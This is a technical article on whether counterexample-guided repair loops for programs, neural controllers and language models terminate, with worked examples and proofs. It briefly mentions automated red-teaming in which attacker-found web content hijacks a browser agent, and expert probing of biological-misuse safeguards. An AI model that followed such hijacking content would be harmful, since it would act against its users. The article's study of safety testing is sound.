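# When counterexample-guided repair of neural policies and language models terminates

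## The repair loop and the guarantees one can ask of it

Counterexample-guided repair is a procedure for making a computer system meet a requirement. A search finds an input on which the system fails, a repair step changes the system to handle that input, and the search runs again on the changed system. Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, has used such a loop for about twenty years under the name counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). Model checking, the automatic checking of designs, uses a closely related method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). Engineers have since applied the idea to neural networks that control machines, and AI companies apply it to language models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle in which an automated attacker finds web content that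 hijacks a browser agent, the company trains the agent to resist it, and the attacker searches again.

Such a loop can remove a failure in every round and still not produce a model free of failures, because removing one failure can create another and a search that finds no failures may have missed some.

### A robot and a shelf

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a shelf at any speed from 0 to 2 metres per second and must stop before hitting it. Its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so from speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop. The designer chooses only the distance d from the shelf at which braking starts, and wants d to be as small as possible because braking early wastes time.

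Algebra gives the answer, d = 2 metres, but the loop can find it without algebra. It starts with d = 0. A search over speeds finds a collision at 1 metre per second. The loop records that speed and picks the smallest d that prevents a collision at every recorded speed, which is half a metre. The next search finds a collision at 2 metres per second, so d becomes 2 metres. No speed in the range now causes a collision, so the loop stops.

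The *learner* picks d, and the *oracle* looks for speeds that cause a collision. The *specification* states what the system must do on every input in a given set. In this example, it requires that there be no collision at any speed from 0 to 2 metres per second. A *counterexample* is an input on which the current system violates the specification, so a speed of 2 metres per second is a counterexample when d = 0.5 but not when d = 2.

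For neural networks, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, make these terms exact. A property is a pair of sets, X and Y, and a network has the property if every input in X produces an output in Y. A specification is a collection of such properties. To repair a network is then to choose its parameters θ so as to

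minimise J(θ), subject to f(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Here f is a function that is non-negative exactly when the output is allowed, and J measures how well the network still does its ordinary job, or how far it has moved from the original. J corresponds to the preference for a small d. Without it, a robot that brakes fifty metres from the shelf would be an acceptable solution. The problem is difficult because the condition must hold for every x in X, and X usually has infinitely many members. The learner therefore solves an easier problem, with the same J but with conditions only at the stored counterexamples x₁, …, x_N, and the oracle checks whether the solution also satisfies all the other conditions.

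A learner is *consistent* if each new candidate handles all the stored counterexamples correctly. Löding, Madhusudan and Neider (2015) explain in *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* that a consistent learner can never propose a refuted candidate again, because the input that refuted it is in the store. A learner that uses only the latest failure may propose a refuted candidate again.

### Verifiers and falsifiers

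A *verifier* is an oracle that finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finds none, the system is correct. A *falsifier* can miss counterexamples, so if it finds none, we know only that this search failed. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, make the same distinction between two kinds of query a learner can make to an oracle. The oracle answers a counterexample query with a failure if it can find one, but it must answer a correctness query with a failure whenever the candidate is wrong.

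A verifier for the robot is easy to build because stopping distance grows with speed, so testing the top speed is enough. Neural networks offer no such shortcut. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes a quantity that must stay positive over a whole box of inputs and computes a guaranteed lower bound on it. If the bound is positive, the entire box is safe. If not, the program splits the box into smaller ones, where the bounds are tighter, and tries again. A falsifier instead tries individual inputs. It might start at a random point, move towards worse behaviour until it can make no further progress, and repeat from another random point. Finding no failure is more reassuring after more restarts, but no number of restarts proves that there is none. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with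 pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) studies the same loop in optimisation and states that an approximate search for the worst case cannot determine with certainty whether a candidate meets all its constraints.

People use falsifiers anyway, mostly because they have to. Corso, Moss and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that autonomous vehicles and similar machines are often too complex for formal verification, and that testing them in the real world can be dangerous. Engineers therefore treat the machine as a black box in a simulator and search for disturbances that make it fail.

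Actual verifiers also depart from the definition. The one Li and colleagues describe can return verified, falsified or unknown. Some verifiers are conservative and reject correct systems, so a guarantee that an oracle misses no violation does not ensure that every violation it reports is real. An oracle that added ten per cent to every stopping distance would require the robot to brake at 2.2 metres. If the aisle left room for only 2.1, the loop would reject every workable distance. Löding and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call honesty, under which an oracle's answer may never exclude a correct system. *Hyperlyve* (2026), which presents an exact verifier for a class of neural networks, raises the practical concern that false counterexamples corrupt the learner's training data.

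### Written specifications and judgements case by case

The robot's specification fits in one sentence, and a program can reason about it for all speeds at once. Many systems have no such specification. No one has written down the set of acceptable replies for a chatbot, for example, though most people can judge whether a single reply is acceptable. In those cases the oracle supplies judgements one at a time. Jha and Seshia's framework allows for this, because the learner has direct access only to the oracle's answers, not to the specification, and the oracle may be a human user. OpenAI has described such a loop for its safeguards against biological misuse, in which specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute probed prototype systems, the company strengthened the safeguards, and testing began again.

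Judging each case separately is sometimes better than relying on a written specification. Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026), in *Self-evolving network verifiers*, use an AI coding agent as the learner to extend a program that predicts how computer networks route traffic. Published standards do not fully determine what routers do. For one tie-breaking rule, widely used router software applies the opposite order of comparison to the one in the standard. Their oracle therefore emulates or simulates the network on a given configuration, and any disagreement between the result and the program's prediction counts as a counterexample.

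The drawback is that a judge of single cases can judge only finitely many of them. Someone or something has to search for those cases, and the search can miss counterexamples. Protogeros and colleagues use a second AI agent that reads the learner's code and writes new tests, and their loop ends when every test passes and that agent can produce no more. They acknowledge that nothing measures how far this is from having no counterexamples left. Two human judges may also disagree about the same reply, and if both verdicts enter the store, no system can satisfy it.

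### Four guarantees

The loop is *sound* if whatever it returns as correct is correct. If the robot's loop uses a verifier and returns d = 2 metres, the robot will stop in time at every permitted speed. Soundness depends on the oracle and hardly at all on the learner. Preciado (2026) observes in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* that the loop changes which candidates reach the oracle but not what a positive answer means. A poor learner therefore cannot make the loop unsound. At worst, the loop never returns anything, in which case it is trivially sound.

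*Completeness* fills that gap by guaranteeing that the loop finds a correct system whenever the learner's search space contains one. The robot's search space contained a correct value, d = 2 metres, and the loop found it. A specification is *realisable* if at least one system in the search space satisfies it. A robot whose sensor reaches only 1.5 metres ahead cannot start braking at 2 metres, so no value of d satisfies the specification, and the loop's failure to find one does not violate completeness.

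*Termination* means that the loop stops after finitely many rounds. The robot's loop stopped after three candidates. Any loop can be made to terminate by limiting the number of rounds. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), a language model tries to guess a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, and the process ends when it finds the target or uses up a fixed number of attempts. Preciado's loop has a similar limit and reports failure on reaching it. Reporting failure is honest, but it doesn't show whether a correct system existed.

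Termination does not guarantee soundness either. If the falsifier in the robot's loop tries only 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres per second, the learner ends up at d = 1.125 metres. The falsifier then finds no more counterexamples and the loop stops, although the robot still hits the shelf at every speed above 1.5 metres per second.

*Convergence* means that successive systems approach a limit, whether or not the loop ever stops. Suppose the oracle is a genuine verifier that, whenever d is below 2, returns the speed √(2 + d), which causes a collision but not the worst one. The learner's answers are then 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Each round halves the gap to 2 metres but never closes it, so the candidates converge on a correct answer although every one of them is wrong. The limit can also be wrong. If the oracle instead returned √(1 + d) for every d below 1, which also causes a collision each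 time, the candidates would approach 1 metre, which is too short at top speed.

Optimisers have long known about this problem. Turan, Jäschke and Kannan (2023), in *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs*, study problems with finitely many unknowns and infinitely many constraints. The classical method solves the problem with a short list of constraints, finds the constraint that the solution violates most, adds it to the list and repeats. Its estimates of the best achievable value converge, but it may never produce a point that satisfies all the constraints in a finite number of rounds. A common remedy is to stop once the worst violation is within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of one centimetre, the creeping robot loop would stop after eight repairs, but at top speed the robot would still need slightly more room than it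 has.

Papers use these words differently. Boetius and colleagues call a counterexample search sound if the failures it reports are real, whereas Preciado calls an oracle sound if its certificates of correctness are right, which is nearly the reverse. Löding and colleagues say a learner "converges" when it reaches a correct candidate after finitely many rounds, which is termination in the sense above.

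### Training by gradient steps

The robot's learner solved its small problem exactly, but learners for neural networks mostly do not, because of how people train these networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from a loss, a formula whose value is large when the network does badly on an example and small when it does well. The training program averages the loss over a set of examples and computes the gradient, which measures how the average would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this process many times until its step budget runs out. To use this as the learner in a repair loop, one adds the counterexamples to the training set and trains some more.

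That recipe does not force the network to handle any particular stored example. If 999 of 1,000 examples have a loss of 0 and the last has a loss of 1, the average is only 0.001, yet the last example may be the failure that the loop was meant to remove. The network also uses the same parameters for every example, so a step that fixes one changes the outputs on others. As Li and colleagues note, gradient descent typically finds only a local minimum, a setting that no small step improves even though better settings exist elsewhere. The budget may also run out before training reaches a local minimum.

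Jha and Seshia trace this to a difference between two fields. Program synthesis aims at exact learning, in which the result must match every example and meet a formal specification. Machine learning usually aims at approximate learning and tolerates some misclassification. An error rate of one per cent is often good for a classifier, but in a repair loop it can mean that the model still fails on old counterexamples. Preciado therefore distinguishes an idealised learner, which satisfies the requirement at every stored point, from the learner he runs, which takes a fixed number of gradient steps on an average.

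### How the loop fails

The loop *oscillates* when repairs undo one another. Suppose the robot must also stop within 1 metre of the shelf so that its arm can reach. With d = 2, it stops 1.5 metres short when it approaches at 1 metre per second, which is too far. A learner that considers only this failure reduces d to 1.5. The robot then hits the shelf at top speed, so the learner raises d back to 2, and this can repeat forever. A consistent learner would have found after one exchange that no single distance meets both requirements, and the designer could have solved the problem by letting d depend on speed. The loop can also oscillate when a correct system is attainable, if the learner trains by gradient steps and each repair undoes an earlier one.

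In an *endless stream of new counterexamples*, repaired failures never return, but the oracle finds a new one after every repair, as in the creeping sequence of braking distances. The candidates may be improving steadily or hardly at all.

The loop can also *stop with failures left* when a falsifier finds nothing, a budget runs out, or people decide the system is good enough.

An engineer can usually recognise oscillation from a log of the rounds, because inputs already in the store start to fail again. An endless stream of new counterexamples is harder to diagnose, because any finite log of it could also come from a long stream that is about to end. A loop that stopped because its falsifier missed a counterexample leaves the same log as one that succeeded, and only a stronger search or a chance discovery can reveal the difference.

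## Program synthesis and model checking

The best-known proofs that a counterexample loop stops come from program synthesis and model checking. In both fields, the learner can be an exact solver and the specification can be a formula. The proofs are short, but each step depends on a condition, and neural networks violate some of them.

### Filling the holes in a program

CEGIS began as a way to spare programmers from writing the most error-prone parts of fast code. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006), the programmer writes a slow, obviously correct program, which serves as the specification, and a *sketch*, which is a fast program with holes in place of the difficult constants. For example, the slow program might find the rightmost 0 in a binary word by checking the bits one by one. The sketch computes ~(x + ?) & (x + ?), where ~ flips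 every bit and & keeps the 1s that two words have in common. The synthesiser has to fill the two holes with 0 and 1.

If the input x has m bits and the holes have k bits altogether, the task is to find hole values c such that

P(x) = S(x, c) for every x in {0,1}^m,

where P is the specification and S is the sketch. The loop works as follows:

1. Put one random input in the store.
2. Search for hole values that make the sketch agree with the specification on every stored input. If there are none, report that no filling of the sketch is correct.
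3. Search for an input on which the filled sketch and the specification disagree. If there is none, return the hole values.
4. Otherwise add that input to the store and go back to step 2.

A SAT solver performs each search. It either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist, so the learner is consistent and the oracle is a verifier.

The largest test was a sketch of one round of the AES cipher with four lookup tables left blank, which gave 32,768 unknown bits. Each input uses only 16 of the 1,024 table entries, so the loop needed many inputs and ran for 655 iterations. The learner took 13 minutes in total and the verifier took 66. The finished cipher took less than ten per cent longer to run than a hand-optimised version. On smaller problems, the number of iterations grew roughly in line with the number of unknown bits and depended little on the number of possible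 inputs.

### Why the loop stops on a finite space

Solar-Lezama and colleagues prove termination by counting inputs. A filled sketch is correct on every stored input, so no input can be a counterexample twice, and there are only 2^m inputs of m bits. The AES sketch has 256 input bits, so the bound is about 10^77 rounds.

A finite number of candidates also bounds the number of refutations, even when there are infinitely many inputs. Suppose the search space contains N candidates. A consistent learner never repeats a refuted candidate, because every later candidate handles the stored input on which the refuted one failed. The learner runs out of candidates after at most N refutations. If the specification is realisable, the loop stops after fewer than N refutations, because no real counterexample can eliminate a correct candidate.

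The proof assumes that the specification stays fixed, so that a stored failure remains a failure, and that the learner and the oracle both finish in each round. It does not require a verifier, so a loop that uses a falsifier instead also terminates, though it is not sound.

*On Counterexample Guided Quantifier Instantiation for Synthesis in CVC4* (Reynolds, Deters and colleagues, 2015) shows a complete run on the small problem of writing a function that returns the larger of two integers a and b.

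| Candidate | Counterexample (a, b) | Candidate's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| b | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| a + b | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| if a ≤ 1 then 1, else a | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| if a ≤ b then b, else a | none | | |

Each candidate gives the right output on all the counterexamples in the rows above it. The constant 1 is correct on (0, 1) and (1, 0), the only inputs in the store at that point. The run took about half a second. The counting proof does not explain why the run ended, because programs can be arbitrarily long, so the search space is infinite.

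### Refining a model instead of repairing a system

CEGAR leaves the system unchanged and refines a simplified model of it until the model is accurate enough to show whether the system meets its specification. Simplification is necessary because a chip with 500 one-bit memory cells can have 2^500 states, or about 10^150, which is too many for a model checker to visit one at a time.

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) groups a system's states and treats each group as one state of an abstract model. The abstract model can move from group A to group B whenever some state in A can move to some state in B. It therefore contains every run of the real system, and usually some runs that the real system cannot perform. If every abstract run meets the specification, so does every real run. If some abstract run violates it, the method must check whether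 the real system can also produce that violation or whether the counterexample is *spurious*.

Their example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The specification requires it to always turn red again. Suppose the abstract model puts green and yellow into one group called "go". Since green can move to yellow, "go" can move to "go", and the abstract light can stay there forever. The loop tests this counterexample by tracking which real states are possible at each step. After red the light must be green, and one step later it must be yellow. The real light cannot stay in "go" for a third step, so the counterexample is spurious. The loop splits "go" into green and yellow, and the new model satisfies the specification.

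The loop must end on a finite-state system because every refinement splits at least one group, so a system with n states allows at most n − 1 refinements. After that many, every group would contain a single state, the abstract model would be identical to the real system, and no spurious counterexamples would remain. Clarke and colleagues prove that their method always gives an answer for specifications whose violations are paths or loops. They also prove that finding the coarsest adequate split is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases, so they settle for a reasonably good split. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 memory cells, the loop found a subtle error after three refinements. Two other model checkers had failed to handle the design.

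Infinite-state systems have no such limit. Suppose a program sets x and y to 0, adds 1 to both any number of times, and reports an error if they differ. The error can never occur. A naive refinement first rules it out after zero repetitions, then after one, then after two, and so on. Each spurious counterexample is removed for good, but a longer one replaces it, so the refinement never ends. *Path Invariants* addresses this by looking for a fact that holds however often the program repeats the loop, here x = y, which removes infinitely many spurious counterexamples at once. This often works, but no method can work for every program, because whether an arbitrary program can reach an error is undecidable.

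Neural networks are an intermediate case. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) consider a network with one output that must never exceed a limit c. They build a smaller network whose output is at least as large as the original's on every input, so if the smaller network never exceeds c, neither does the original. To build it, they first replace each hidden neuron with up to four copies, sorted by the sign of their outgoing weights and by whether increasing the neuron's value raises or lowers the output. They can then merge neurons of the same kind in the same layer, until each hidden layer has at most four.

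Checking for spurious counterexamples is much easier here than for a chip, because one only has to run the original network on the input. If the counterexample is spurious, the loop splits a merged neuron. There are only finitely many merges to undo, so the loop stops, at worst when it has rebuilt a network equivalent to the original. In that case the verifier still has to check a full-sized network, and the earlier rounds have wasted time. In Elboher and colleagues' tests on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, however, a small abstract network was enough to settle most of the questions, and the method was usually much faster than the same verifier without abstraction. In later work on the same idea, *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) chooses the splits that recover the most accuracy on the current counterexample, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural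 Networks* (2025) adds a proof of the result.

A repair loop that uses such a verifier contains a second loop, and the outer loop can only terminate if the inner one does.

### Infinite search spaces

If the search space is infinite, a consistent learner can keep proposing new wrong candidates forever. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, examine whether better counterexamples can prevent this, and their 2015 paper extends the results. They represent a program by the set of natural numbers it accepts. The learner receives positive examples, which are numbers the correct program accepts, and counterexamples, which are numbers the current candidate wrongly accepts. It succeeds if it settles on the correct program after finitely many examples. This is weaker than termination, because the learner doesn't have to detect that it has settled.

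Jha and Seshia prove that an oracle that always returns the smallest counterexample makes no additional class of programs learnable, because the learner can find that counterexample with an ordinary oracle. Suppose the ordinary oracle returns 40. The learner can take each smaller number that its candidate accepts, in increasing order, and submit a candidate with only that member. The first number the oracle rejects is the smallest counterexample, and if it rejects none, the smallest is 40. This takes at most 40 extra queries, so an oracle that returns the smallest counterexample can only save time. For instance, if the unknown program accepts the points of a rectangle around the origin, the counterexamples closest to the origin lie just outside its edges, which may help the learner find those edges sooner.

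Restricting the oracle does make a difference. Engineers often simulate a design only for as long as the longest run they know to be good. In Jha and Seshia's model, this corresponds to an oracle that returns a counterexample only if it is smaller than some positive example the learner has already seen. Suppose the correct set is either all the natural numbers or one of the finite sets {0, …, i}. With an ordinary oracle, the learner proposes all the natural numbers, and any counterexample proves that the correct set is finite. The largest positive example then gives the answer. The restricted oracle never returns anything, because every failure is larger than every positive example, and the learner cannot distinguish a large finite set from the set of all numbers. (The published proof uses the finite sets alone, which is not quite enough, since a learner can identify those from the largest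 positive example without any oracle.)

The restriction can also help a learner with finite memory. Such a learner forgets most of its examples, but the restricted oracle's answers depend on how large those examples were. By submitting suitable one-member candidates, the learner can work out an upper limit on their size and then recover them. Jha and Seshia construct a class of programs that, they argue, a finite-memory learner can synthesise only with the restricted oracle. With finite memory, therefore, each kind of oracle allows the learner to synthesise programs that the other does not. For a learner with unlimited memory, which has no forgotten examples to recover, the restricted oracle is strictly weaker.

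Changing the learner is more promising. Löding and colleagues describe three ways to guarantee that the learner finds a correct candidate after finitely many rounds, provided the specification is realisable and the oracle never excludes a correct candidate. The simplest is to make the search space finite and use a consistent learner, as in the proof above.

Another approach is to order the candidates by complexity, with only finitely many at or below any given level, and always propose one of the simplest that agree with the stored counterexamples. If a candidate T is correct, it agrees with every counterexample, so the learner never proposes anything more complex than T. That leaves finitely many candidates, and the learner never repeats one, so the loop stops. Löding and colleagues call this an Occam learner, though they point out that any ordering with finitely many candidates up to each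 point would work, whether or not it measures simplicity. Reynolds and colleagues order programs by size. Their solver tries programs of size n + 1 only after exhausting size n, so it finds a solution whenever one exists and can run forever only when none does. During a long run, users cannot tell whether a solution exists, because they don't know in advance how large it would be.

The remaining recipe uses the content of the counterexamples. Suppose the learner is looking for an interval of integers, which may extend to infinity in either direction. It first proposes the empty interval. If that is wrong, the oracle must return a number that belongs to every correct interval, say 2. The learner then always proposes the largest interval that contains 2 and excludes every number the oracle has ruled out, starting with all the integers. If the oracle returns 9, the learner proposes everything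 up to 8, and if the oracle then returns −7, it proposes the interval from −6 to 8. Only finitely many integers are left to remove, so the loop must stop. If the interval didn't have to contain 2, the learner could propose everything up to 0, then everything up to −1, then everything up to −2, and never finish. The general version relies on a *well-quasi-order*, an ordering in which every infinite sequence contains some element that is less than or equal to a later one. If the learner always proposes a largest consistent candidate, no wrong candidate is less than or equal to a later one, so the sequence of wrong candidates must be finite.

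None of these recipes applies to the warehouse robot whose braking distance crept towards 2 metres, because there are infinitely many real numbers between any two candidate distances. If the designer allows only whole centimetres, the repair after each collision raises the distance by at least one centimetre, so the loop stops after at most 200 repairs.

### How many mistakes an opponent can force

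The *teaching dimension* of a class gives a lower bound on when a loop stops. It is the number of labelled examples that a helpful teacher needs, in the worst case, to single out one member of the class. For example, suppose there are n inputs and n alarms, each of which sounds on exactly one input, different for each alarm. The class also contains an alarm that never sounds. To single out this silent alarm, the teacher must show that it stays silent on all n inputs, so the teaching dimension is n.

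Jha and Seshia state that no loop can identify every program in a class with fewer examples than the teaching dimension. This is right if the examples alone must identify the program, but a verifier also confirms that a program is correct when it finds no counterexample. A learner with a verifier can therefore propose the silent alarm first, and if that is wrong, the one counterexample identifies the correct alarm. A falsifier's failure to find a counterexample doesn't confirm that the proposal is correct, so the learner needs all n inputs to rule out the other alarms.

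The *Littlestone dimension* of a class, named after the computer scientist Nick Littlestone, is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on an optimal learner in a prediction game. In each round, the opponent presents an input, the learner predicts yes or no, and the opponent reveals the correct answer. The opponent may choose inputs and answers freely as long as some member of the class agrees with all the answers so far. A counterexample is such a mistake, since it is an input on which the current candidate gives the wrong answer. A repair loop with an optimal learner therefore receives no more counterexamples than the Littlestone dimension, however the oracle chooses them.

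For a finite class of N classifiers, the dimension is at most log₂ N. The learner can predict by majority vote among the classifiers that agree with the answers so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of these classifiers, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes on a class of a million. An arbitrary consistent learner has a much weaker guarantee because it may eliminate only one classifier per round.

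Even a very simple infinite class can have an infinite Littlestone dimension. Consider classifiers that answer yes when x is at least some threshold t between 0 and 1. The opponent presents 1/2 and declares the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it was. If the correct answer is yes, t is at most 1/2, and otherwise it is above 1/2. The opponent then presents the midpoint of the remaining half and again declares the prediction wrong. After k rounds the learner has made k mistakes, and the opponent can continue indefinitely because the remaining interval, of length 1/2^k, still contains infinitely many possible thresholds.

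Thresholds are nevertheless among the easiest things to learn from random examples. With a few hundred examples, a learner can usually locate t well enough to misclassify very few new ones. The difficulty arises only when an opponent chooses the inputs and the learner must get all of them right, as in a repair loop.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021), Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro apply this theory to attacks on classifiers. A robust classifier must correctly classify each example and every altered version an attacker could produce. The learner does not know which alterations are possible and can only submit a classifier and an example to an attack oracle, which returns an alteration that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists.

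If the Littlestone dimension d is finite and some classifier in the class is robust, a simple loop finds a classifier that is robust on all m training examples. It cycles through the examples and calls the oracle on each. Whenever an attack succeeds, it gives the altered example and its correct label to a learner that makes at most d mistakes. It stops after m unsuccessful attacks in a row. At most d attacks can succeed, so the loop makes at most m(d + 1) calls. With enough training examples, the resulting classifier is also robust on most new ones. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro also prove a lower bound on the number of calls. It grows much more slowly than d but without limit, so no fixed number of calls is enough for a class such as thresholds, where d is infinite.

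The limit of d successful attacks holds for any attacker, however weak. But when a weak attacker finds no more successful attacks, the classifier is safe only from attacks that this attacker would find.

### A network with a thousand weights

A single artificial neuron with one input can act as a threshold. A class of networks with real-valued weights therefore normally has an infinite Littlestone dimension, so the theory gives no limit on the number of counterexamples. The same problem affects repair formulated as robust optimisation, where the parameters are also real numbers.

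Computers store weights with finite precision, so in practice the search space is always finite. The counting proof therefore guarantees that a consistent learner will stop, but its limit on the number of rounds is too large to be useful. A tiny network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each has 2^8000 possible settings, or about 10^2408, and the limit is one round per setting. A computer testing a billion settings per second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27. Majority voting would reduce the limit to 8,000 mistakes for a yes-or-no classifier, but the learner would have to count the votes of up to 10^2408 networks in every round.

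The size of the search space is only part of the difficulty. The AES sketch had about 10^9864 possible fillings, far more than the number of possible settings of the tiny network, yet the loop finished in 655 rounds. It helped that the unknown table entries were largely independent and that the SAT solver found a filling that was correct on every stored input in each round. A neural network lacks both advantages because all its inputs share the same weights and gradient training is not guaranteed to find weights that are correct on every stored input.

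If the learner is inconsistent, the proof fails at the step where a later candidate must differ from a refuted one. A repair can bring back an old failure, an effect called forgetting, and the loop can return to a network it has already rejected. On a finite space, a loop that runs long enough must do so because it runs out of new networks, so finiteness does not prevent oscillation.

An engineer can restore the missing condition by training the network until it passes every stored counterexample before calling the oracle again. The loop then never repeats a refuted network. However, gradient training is not guaranteed to find a network that passes all the counterexamples, even if one exists, so the loop may get stuck in a single round.

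## Neural networks repaired against a written specification

Even if the learner finds the best network that handles all the stored counterexamples in every round, the loop might run forever. The counting proofs from program synthesis do not apply, because the weights are real numbers and there are infinitely many inputs. Boetius and colleagues analyse this idealised loop by treating repair as robust optimisation, in which a solution must satisfy a constraint for every possible value of an uncertain quantity, in this case the network's input.

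One of their test cases is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft made up of 45 small networks. Each network receives five measurements of an encounter with another aircraft and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. For this property, f, which is non-negative exactly when the output is allowed, is the highest of the other four scores minus the score for "clear of conflict". In 34 of the networks, f is negative for some input that the property covers.

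In each round, the learner chooses the parameters θ with the lowest J among those that satisfy the property on every stored counterexample. The verifier then finds the input x in X at which f(net_θ(x)) is lowest. If that value is at least 0, the loop stops and returns θ. Otherwise the loop stores x, which is the *worst* counterexample because it violates the property by the largest amount. Boetius and colleagues use the term *optimal* for a verifier that finds the worst counterexample and *early-exit* for one that stops at the first counterexample it finds.

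If the loop stops, the network it returns is correct, and no correct network has a lower J. In the last round, the learner chose the network with the lowest J among those that handle the stored counterexamples. Every correct network also handles those counterexamples, so none can have a lower J.

### Models whose worst inputs lie at corners

For some simple models, the loop must stop. Suppose the model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, f is also linear, and X is a box. Then f changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the box, so its lowest value occurs at one of the box's finitely many corners. The learner stores each corner the verifier returns, so every later model satisfies the specification there. If the verifier returns the same corner twice, the worst input is not a violation and the loop stops. The loop therefore makes at most one repair per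 corner.

This proof works for any J and any closed region with flat sides, and it requires f to be linear only in the input. It therefore covers linear regression, linear support vector machines and deep linear networks, in which the weights of successive layers multiply one another. The bound on the number of repairs is again far too large to be useful when the input has many dimensions. A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, or about 10^236 for an image of 28 × 28 pixels.

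Boetius and colleagues extend the result to single neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, or the sigmoid, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. Because neither function ever decreases, f does not rise in one of the two directions along each coordinate. Starting from a worst input, one can therefore move in that direction to the side of the box and reach an input that is just as bad. Repeating this for every coordinate leads to a corner that is as bad as the starting point. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 over a whole region, so many inputs can be equally bad, and the proof assumes that the verifier returns a corner in such a tie.

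### Unbounded inputs

If the inputs are unbounded, the repair loop can move further and further from the answer. In Boetius and colleagues' example, a network with one parameter θ has two outputs, [−θ]⁺ and [θ − x]⁺, where [z]⁺ is the ReLU function max(0, z). The specification requires the outputs to add up to at least 1 for every real input x. The cost J is the first output, [−θ]⁺. The lowest-cost θ that meets the specification is −1, where J = 1.

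Suppose the loop starts with a θ whose objective value is 0, such as θ = 0. Both outputs are then 0 for every x ≥ 0, and no input gives a worse result, so the verifier may return x = 0. Setting θ = −1 would repair this counterexample with an objective value of 1, but θ = 1 also repairs it with a value of 0, so the learner, which minimizes the objective, chooses θ = 1. The verifier then returns x = 1, the learner moves to θ = 2, and the loop continues this way forever. Each repair moves θ further from −1, even though every counterexample is a worst-case one and the learner solves its problem exactly.

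Boetius and colleagues also build an ordinary fully connected network that behaves the same way when the learner may change only one of its parameters. They note that a learner that uses gradient steps would not even run away on these problems, because the violation is equally large throughout the region around the counterexample and so the gradient gives no direction in which to move.

Bounding the inputs makes the repair loop in this example terminate. If x must lie between 0 and 10, each repair still raises θ by at least 1, but θ = 11 handles every input, so the loop stops after at most 11 repairs.

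### Bounded inputs

Most specifications for neural networks limit the inputs, and Boetius and colleagues leave open whether repair terminates in this case. The argument about corners fails because the worst input of a full network can lie anywhere inside the box and can move when the parameters change. The runaway example also fails, because counterexamples inside a box cannot grow without bound.

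Later papers have not settled when repair terminates. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop returns a safe policy if it terminates, but that termination is not guaranteed in general. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) still cites Boetius and colleagues for the point that repair by further training gives up any guarantee of termination or progress.

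A very small network is enough, however, to show that bounded inputs do not guarantee termination. Take

net_θ(x) = 1 − [x]⁺ + 2[x − θ]⁺ for x from 0 to 2,

and require the output never to be negative. The original network has θ = 2, and J is the distance |θ − 2|, so the learner changes θ as little as it can. As x increases, the output falls until x = θ and rises afterwards. The worst input is therefore x = θ, where the output is 1 − θ, and the network is correct when θ is at most 1.

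The original network outputs −1 at x = 2. The learner lowers θ to 1.5 to raise that output to 0. The worst input is now x = 1.5, with an output of −0.5, and the next repair lowers θ to 1.25. Later repairs lower it to 1.125, 1.0625 and so on. Each repair halves the distance between θ and 1, so θ never reaches 1. The loop therefore never stops, even though the inputs are bounded, a correct network exists, the learner is exact and the verifier always returns the worst counterexample.

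In this example only θ can change. Letting the other six weights and biases change too makes no difference if J sums the absolute changes to all seven parameters and weights those six tenfold. Changing θ alone still removes each counterexample with the smallest J, so the loop makes the same sequence of repairs. Therefore no termination guarantee can cover every network and every J. It remains unknown which trained networks avoid this behaviour with the losses that engineers use in practice.

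The candidates do at least approach the right answer. Blankenship and Falk (1976), in *Infinitely constrained optimization problems*, proved that the loop converges if the functions are continuous and the sets of candidates and inputs are closed and bounded. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) states a version of the theorem in which either the loop stops at an optimal solution or every accumulation point of its candidates is optimal. The theorem applies to loops that use the worst counterexample in each round, and it does not establish when they stop.

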